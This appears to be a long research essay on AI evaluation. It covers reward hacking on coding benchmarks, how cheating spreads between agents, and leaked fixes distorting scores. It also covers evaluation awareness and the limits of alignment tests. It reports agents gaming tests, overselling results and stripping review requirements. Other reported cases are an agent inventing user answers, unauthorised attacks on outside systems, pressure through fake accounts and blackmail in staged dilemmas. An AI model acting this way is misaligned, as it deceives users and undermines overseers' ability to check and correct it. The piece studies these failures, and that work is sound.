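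The choice of task also changes how models compare. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on several tests. All four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the ImpossibleBench tasks they attempted, and on at most 2 percent of those in EvilGenie, another programming test. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A ranking based on a single test would measure only how readily these models use one kind of shortcut.

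How developers train a model also matters. In Thaman's experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but on the standard versions Opus never cheated and o3 cheated 11.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as the same pretrained model. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it fits the increases that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found after reasoning training.

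Good results for one family of models may not carry over to other tasks. According to Rogero, METR found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode test. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's standard software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against pooling rates from such different tests or inferring a general effect of scale from them. That seems right, because greater ability can affect cheating in either direction. A model that can do the work has less need for a shortcut, but it may also be able to carry out exploits that a weaker model couldn't. People also give more capable models harder tasks, and Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks, as did Roth and colleagues. A more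 capable model could therefore cheat less on every fixed task and still cheat more often in use.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these rates describe agents working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test what happens when agents can see one another's work. The tasks were ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

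When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The agents' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so further training can't explain the difference.

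Even before any teammate had submitted work, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. Knowing how the grader worked was apparently enough to make agents more likely to break an explicit rule.

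Agents may copy an accepted cheat because it suggests that the system tolerates cheating and because it shows them how to cheat. Both reasons seem to matter. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents were told in an added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the first reason, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent further cheating if other agents can still read it.

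Warnings from honest teammates worked best early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 percent if the record showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled, one planted cheat led 11 percent of agents to cheat in the next round and 30 percent three rounds later. But the cheating didn't always last. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks who went on to a second problem cheated on it.

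About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So contagion is not inevitable, but a developer who tested only single agents would not have known which models were susceptible.

### Real coding sessions

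*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, looked for similar behaviour in 8,600 sessions of ordinary use, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the work of Transluce's own staff. These sessions seldom have a score. The user is the closest thing to a grader, and often relies on the agent's report to decide whether the work is finished.

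A language model checked each session for "overselling", where the agent gives a misleadingly good account of its work, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens a test or review process without permission. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat: all cases | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce's staff: all cases | Transluce's staff: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
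| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent needed a reviewer's approval to add its code to a project's main version. It removed the requirement, added the code and then restored the requirement. In another, a tool for asking the user questions failed and returned 16 blank replies. The agent invented all 16 answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

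The two sets of sessions differ too much for a single rate to describe coding agents in general. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Some users seemed content for agents to skip the usual process. Transluce took most care to avoid false alarms in the severe cases, so the figures of about 2 percent are more reliable than the totals. It also warns against using the data to compare models, because people gave different models different work.

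The consequences can extend beyond the user's own project. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to do well on an internal test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Do contrived tasks overstate the problem?

Critics can reasonably object that a model facing an impossible task has no good way to satisfy its user. The loosest ImpossibleBench prompt tells a model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but a faulty test contradicts the specification. The model must disobey one of these instructions, whether it writes special code to pass that test or honest code that fails it. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on one set of problems when the prompt settled this conflict, which suggests that much of its earlier cheating came from confusion about priorities. METR likewise accepts that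 models may treat some of its tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

There is a similar doubt about the planted files. The note in Roth and colleagues' folder says that the folder holds the solutions and tests used to validate the tasks, but it doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read them, told the user it had done so and offered to start again without them. The software recorded this as reward hacking, though a user who read that message would not have been misled.

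However, the objection doesn't apply to Thaman's tasks or SpecBench, where honest solutions exist. Nor does it explain o3's statement that its own plan went against the user's wishes. Loopholes also occur in tasks that researchers didn't design to contain them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five existing benchmarks, in which three models were told to look for ways to pass without doing the work. They found one in 22 percent of the tasks. That figure doesn't measure how often models would cheat without such instructions.

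Some rates may also be too low. METR's two methods of detecting cheating each missed cases that the other found. Roth and colleagues' software records only access to the planted files, so it misses any other exploit.

The objection applies most strongly to treating the highest figures as rates for everyday work. Suppose a model cheats on 76 percent of tasks that it can't complete honestly and on 1 percent of the rest. It will cheat on about 2.5 percent of all tasks if 2 percent can't be completed honestly, and on 16 percent if 20 percent can't. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how often people give models faulty tests or work beyond their abilities, which none of these experiments measured.

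## What does a benchmark score measure once models can exploit the test?

Most people learn what a new model can do from its benchmark scores. To produce a score, an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and specifies the tools, memory and time it may use. A grader, usually a program, then marks each result, and the score is typically the percentage of tasks passed. SWE-bench Pro, a common test of programming, has 731 public tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. In each task, the model has to make a change that the project's programmers once made. It passes if its code satisfies new tests for that change and breaks nothing that worked before. According to OpenAI, the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

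The evaluator wants to know how well models can program, and the pass rate is a proxy for that. It can rise without any improvement in programming:

- Leaked answers. The model finds the solution online or remembers it from training. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (2026) describes a coding test from which the company removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the official fix.
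- Weak automatic checks. A program that covers little of the task passes incomplete work, such as the lookup table that stood in for a C compiler.
- Training aimed at the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT.
- A favourable setup. The same model does better with more memory or better tools.

Any of these can make a score misstate how much a model can do. They make the ranking of models wrong only if they help some models more than others. A leak that adds ten points to every score leaves the ranking intact. An accurate ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two models, but not for someone deciding whether either could run a project unsupervised.

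### Looking up the fix

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools and trains its own models, examined 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor built an AI agent to read the problem and the full record of each run, without seeing whether the run had passed. The agent judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. Mostly, the model had found the finished change on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9 percent of all runs, it had taken the fix from the project's history, which was included with the task.

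In a related benchmark, one agent was trying to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the copy of the program installed on its machine was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Jain gives no error rate for the AI auditor, and Cursor has a commercial interest in the finding, since it recommends its own benchmark, built from private code, as less exposed to this problem. But Cursor also reran the tests without the auditor in a sealed setup, with the project history removed and the internet blocked except for approved package downloads. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, which doesn't help Cursor promote the model.

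The 63 percent figure counts every pass for which Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix, including tasks it could have solved itself. At 87.1 percent, it passed about 637 tasks, of which it retrieved fixes for about 401 and worked out 236. In the sealed setup, it passed about 534. If these included the same 236 and none of the tasks it had failed before, the other 298 were tasks whose fixes it had previously retrieved. On that assumption, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks for which it had copied a fix. The sealed score is still an estimate of its ability, because the seal also blocks legitimate reading of documentation and cannot stop a model from remembering a fix.

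Looking up a published fix would not normally count as misconduct, and a programmer with a real bug would welcome it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its guidance on cheating in evaluations, last updated in December 2025, that what matters for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. Whether the model broke an explicit rule, or should have known better, is a separate question. Copying a fix spoils a SWE-bench Pro score because the evaluator wants to know whether the model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The same search might be part of the task, as Jain accepts, in a test of how well agents use everything around a project.

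NIST warns that a score that rests on a loophole may not predict performance outside the test, and that comparisons become unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions. It cites Scale AI, another evaluator, which found models searching the web for answers to the benchmarks they were taking. Blocking the site that hosted many of those benchmarks lowered performance by about 15 percent.

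### What the leak did to the ranking

Cursor also ran 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, in both setups. Some of the results, with ranks out of 18:

| Model and effort | Standard setup | Sealed setup | Rank, standard to sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 to 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 to 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 to 18 |
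| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 to 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 to 8 |

The top seven models kept their places, except that fourth and fifth swapped, although each lost between 3.7 and 9.1 points. Their standard scores were therefore too high but ranked them nearly correctly. Further down, both the scores and the ranking were wrong. Places 8 to 18 were within about four points of one another in the standard setup, so a model that used the leak slightly more than its neighbours could jump several places.

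The leak also exaggerated how fast the models improved. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard setup but by only 6.0 in the sealed one. The newer model is better, but more than half of its apparent lead came from access to the answers. The order of the Opus models at maximum effort was the same in both setups.

These gaps also depend on how the models are prompted and tested. Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping, and that the maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the future history from their task files.

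### Three ways to count a cheat

METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the estimated length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so often on the tasks that its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts. METR (2026) published the estimates from all three scoring methods.

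| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR declined to treat any of these estimates as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Sol's rank among other models is as uncertain as its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

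Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work. In Cursor's runs, this rule would have given Opus 4.8 Max about 32 percent on SWE-bench Pro, but the model scored 73 percent when it couldn't reach the answers. Such an underestimate should alarm an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities. Discarding the attempts is no better if models cheat mostly on the hardest tasks. For several of METR's long tasks, discarding them left no data, so the resulting interval extends to more than a year of continuous work. Evaluators can avoid this choice by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, at least for the loopholes they know about.

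METR still had to assess risk, and it concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This fallback is reasonable but not independent, since OpenAI supplied the scores and the other benchmarks may have loopholes too. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

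### One model, two setups

A change in the test setup can also move a score by about 30 points without anybody cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in an adapted one.

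ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why an earlier version of the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in an adapted one. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the standard score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent, but the adapted score only from 98.4 to 98.6 percent. The standard score therefore seems to depend a good deal on how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning.

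OpenAI had complained about this in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics but did badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score to the same missing memory. With OpenAI's settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. The complaint is fair, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number and its *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the 99.9 in its opening summary. Nothing in the adapter supplies an answer, and a customer using the model through OpenAI's own tools can have the memory switched on.

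The adapted score is better evidence of what Astra can do at all, but comparing Astra with a rival requires equivalent conditions. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 percent in the standard setup, nearly nine points above Astra. Comparing Fable's 79 percent with Astra's adapted score of 100 percent would put Astra ahead, but the two scores come from different setups. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) avoids this problem on SWE-bench Pro by running every model in the same plain setup, as described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Even then, the setup may suit one model's usual way of working better than another's.

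### Benchmarks against staff work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the results against the standard they expect of an employee. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the staff tasks Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 82 percent, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

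These percentages measure the share of a marking scheme that a model satisfied, and some items are much easier than others. In the October round, Hong and her co-authors describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that can earn marks for its layout, code and charts and still be worthless. Hong and her co-authors say they would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

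The staff tasks are not enough to show that the index is wrong. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation with its own house style, and the leading Claude and GPT models tied at 65 percent. Other tests built to resemble professional work rank the models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but call it bad at software engineering. Epoch's own index shows a similar split between overall and software results. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the earlier Astra scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 overall, but 164 to its 167 on software.

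Some of the disagreement about how models rank therefore comes from how different fields are weighted, not from exploited tests. If one model is better at mathematics and another at software, their overall order depends on those weights, and there may be no true ranking against which to check an index.

### Real gains and repaired tests

Scores are still useful, because benchmarks tend to rise together and evaluators can look for one that rises alone. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how a model in training at their company, Poolside, gained 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, reaching a score that would have topped the leaderboard. Its other scores hadn't moved, so they suspected a trick, and they found that the agent was reading reference solutions in the project history. Closing that leak exposed further layers of reward hacking.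 Comparing benchmarks this way works only if the others don't share the same leak.

Human judges also see progress. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design, and asks evaluators whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. No agent earned these scores by downloading a bug fix, but CAIS also gave the newer models better supporting software, so the models themselves account for only part of the rise. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now delegate some of that work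 to it.

Evaluators also fix their tests, though slowly. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit that found faulty tests in that set too, and the company moved to SWE-bench Pro. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports corrections to 102 of that benchmark's 731 tasks. Epoch has also started reviewing benchmarks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list one benchmark in a batch of eight as verified, three as flawed and four as lacking enough information to judge.

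Most of the SWE-bench Pro corrections concerned tests that were too narrow, which lower scores. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a task whose instructions showed one space before a symbol while the hidden test required two. Such faults are easier to find than tests that accept bad work, because people investigate when a capable model fails. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. People have less reason to investigate a pass, so an overly lenient test can go unnoticed much longer.

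Narrow tests also limit how high a model can score honestly. Vaughan counts 75 of them, about a tenth of SWE-bench Pro, so a model that solved every problem properly but couldn't guess the hidden details would score around 90 percent on the uncorrected version. A much higher score would have been better evidence of a leak than of skill.

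## Does a good result on an alignment test predict behaviour elsewhere?

A model has to be able to program to pass a sound programming test, but it can pass an honesty test without being honest in general, because it only has to be honest during the test. A capable model can also usually predict what the evaluator would count as honest. Anyone who relies on an alignment test is therefore assuming that the model will behave the same way in other situations, including when nobody is grading it.

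### What the tests measure

In the simplest alignment tests, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. Other tests measure whether a model stays honest under pressure, like the task in which o3 had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing its work.

Researchers also stage dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's emails and learns that someone called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The test records whether the agent blackmails him. Related scenarios give the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Such scenarios are called honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. Automated audits test more widely by having an AI model try out many scenarios and look for many kinds of misbehaviour.

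A model can do well on one of these tests and worse on a closely related one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no case of the models it tested sabotaging research unprompted. It also ran continuation tests, placing each model partway through an act of sabotage and recording whether it carried on. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did.

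### Two uses of one score

Developers use alignment scores to decide whether to release a model. They also use the scores to guide training, either by turning the test into a reward or by adding training examples that resemble it. Training a model in either way makes its score less informative for the release decision.

If half of all candidate models have a serious flaw, and sound models pass a test 95 percent of the time and flawed ones 20 percent, then a model that passes is about 83 percent likely to be sound. Suppose the developer then trains the flawed models on similar cases until 90 percent of them pass. If this has taught them only how to behave in such cases, half of the models are still flawed, and one that passes is only about 51 percent likely to be sound, barely more than the 50 percent chance before the test.

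The higher pass rate is good news if the training removed the flaw itself. But the score would be the same if the flaw remained, so the developer needs a different test to tell whether the flaw is gone.

### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues compared both kinds of training at Anthropic. While training its Claude 4 models, the company had found that they sometimes resorted to blackmail in the staged dilemma. The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little, reducing average misbehaviour across the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios from 22 to 15 percent.

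They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as one asking the assistant to think carefully about its role and to work openly within the rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained what was wrong with the alternative. Training on the new set worked far better.

Finally, they tried data that looked quite different from the test. In this data, a user asks Claude for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal. Claude gives a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The table gives each dataset's size in tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

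| Added training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in staged dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored the same on the test but differed on a separate automated audit. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5,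 which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on the test risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

The quality of the advice mattered. Claude drafted each answer, then reviewed it against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

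### Why the advice carried over

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 behaved badly because of a gap in its training. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats without tools. When it acted as an agent with access to a company's email, it seems to have relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a version of the research sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

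If this is right, changing what a model expects of AI characters should help, even if its training includes no examples of the right behaviour in the test. The researchers trained models on artificial documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described how an AI calmly handled a difficult conversation and what it was thinking. In a further experiment, the benefit of the documents persisted after reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

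The researchers also made an almost trivial change to ordinary safety training chats. They added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the task and wrote more varied background instructions. Behaviour in the staged dilemmas then improved faster during training. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from a difference as superficial as whether the prompt lists tools.

Work by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggests why examples of good behaviour aren't enough. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values, because the examples fitted more than one set of values and the documents influenced which set a model learned. The CoinRun agent's training was ambiguous in the same way, since it fitted both "get the coin" and "run right".

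There is reason for caution about how far Anthropic's results extend, because the researchers used the staged dilemmas to compare many versions of their training data, which is a mild form of optimising against the test. If a developer built 20 versions of a model that all misbehaved in 5 percent of dilemmas, and tested each on 100 dilemmas, there would be a 53 percent chance that at least one version misbehaved no more than once. The developer might then choose that version and report a rate of 1 percent or less. Such luck can't explain a fall from 22 percent to 1 percent, but it's a good reason to put more weight on the separate audit, which is better evidence that the advice did more than improve the score.

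That audit is also Anthropic's own, and it covers a limited range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of zero in the dilemmas does not guarantee how it will behave in other situations. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. So a test that asks a model to describe Claude's values may partly measure how well the model has memorised them.

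### When cheating at code spreads

Training unrelated to an alignment test can also make alignment worse. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to exploit coding tasks during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero, deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research then became drastically more common. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training that rewards one narrow kind of bad behaviour also produces others.

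Anthropic then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. An evaluator who tested this model only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was solved. Similarly, Claude 4's safety training worked in chat but did not carry over to tool use. Both cases come from one company, but they suggest that a good score in chat is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent.

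A more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't strengthen a habit of defying them. Developers can also still see which tasks have loopholes. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why the method works, and that the researchers recommend it only as one defence among several.

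Kutasov and colleagues describe something like the reverse. They put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of very good behaviour, and training on these reduced misbehaviour further. In both cases, what a model learned from an example seems to have depended on the accompanying instructions as well as the behaviour.

That dependence could also make a test miss bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so the bad behaviour returns when a trigger appears. Rogero cites it as evidence of gaps in inoculation prompting. For example, a model that has learned to cheat only with permission might treat a harmless phrase in a user's prompt as permission, and a test without that phrase would not detect the cheating.

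Developers might try to catch such problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but penalising the bad intentions they find there can teach the model to hide them. Training on good character doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the reward encourages it, and Khursheed and colleagues' experiments suggest that character training wouldn't, because an opposing reward soon overrode it.

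### Models that recognise a test

Alignment tests also have a weakness that most other measurements lack, because a language model may recognise that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour. AISI calls this problem, known as evaluation awareness, a key issue for these tests.

Models increasingly notice how they are assessed, as o3 did during its capabilities training. Højmark and colleagues cite two recent findings from Anthropic's system cards. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its training environment could be exploited for reward, which sometimes affected its behaviour.

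The 5 percent figure is useful because it doesn't depend on the model writing its thoughts down. However, it comes from reinforcement learning, not alignment tests, and a model aware of a grader may not act differently. The true rate could also be higher if the monitor misses cases.

A reward-seeking model that thinks the grader rewards honesty will score as well on an honesty test as a model that values honesty for its own sake. The late o3 checkpoint's promise-keeping depended mainly on what it believed the grader rewarded, so it would have looked honest or dishonest depending on that belief.

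Training such a model to behave better may not help. Højmark and colleagues point out that penalising misbehaviour may only correct the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, without changing its aim of satisfying the grader. Even if the grader never made a mistake, the model might behave differently once grading stopped or no longer influenced it.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. AISI adapted Petri, an auditing framework from Anthropic, into a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. But a realistic test can't show what a model would do if it were certain that nobody was watching, and evaluators have to keep making tests more realistic as models get better at spotting them.

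### When the test turned out to be real

A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may be less careful than one that knows it could hurt someone, in which case the test would make it look worse than it is. It can still do real damage if that belief is wrong.

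A later incident led to a dispute about how awareness affects a test result. AISI gave several models a challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

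Anthropic and AISI both investigated afterwards and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised that they were in a test. The example with flawed and sound models has the same ambiguity, and more runs of the same scenario won't resolve it. A more promising approach would be to vary the signs that give a test away, keep everything else the same, and see whether the newer models' advantage shrinks as those signs disappear.

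### Scores that rise with general ability

Safety tests can mislead even when models aren't deceptive. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the safety scores rose as models became more capable. A developer could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The improvement still has value, since a model that knows more will make fewer false statements, which benefits its users. But it would have happened anyway, so it is weak evidence that the developer's safety work had any effect.

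Recent tests of conduct seem less open to this objection. In AISI's continuation tests, Mythos Preview did worse than the less capable Opus 4.6, and on ImpossibleBench more capable models generally cheated more, so these tests can't just be measuring general ability. But greater ability may help a model recognise that it is being tested. If the next generation of models scores better, its developers will have to work out whether the models behave better or have become better at recognising tests.

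### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Developers have begun to combine test results with other evidence in formal arguments about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which runs throughout a model's behaviour, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment.

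For misalignment that depends on context, the report claims instead that the expected harm is low. This is sensible, because testing is much better at ruling out a problem that shows up everywhere than one that needs a particular trigger. The report's limitations include the possibilities that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

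Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

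Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions.

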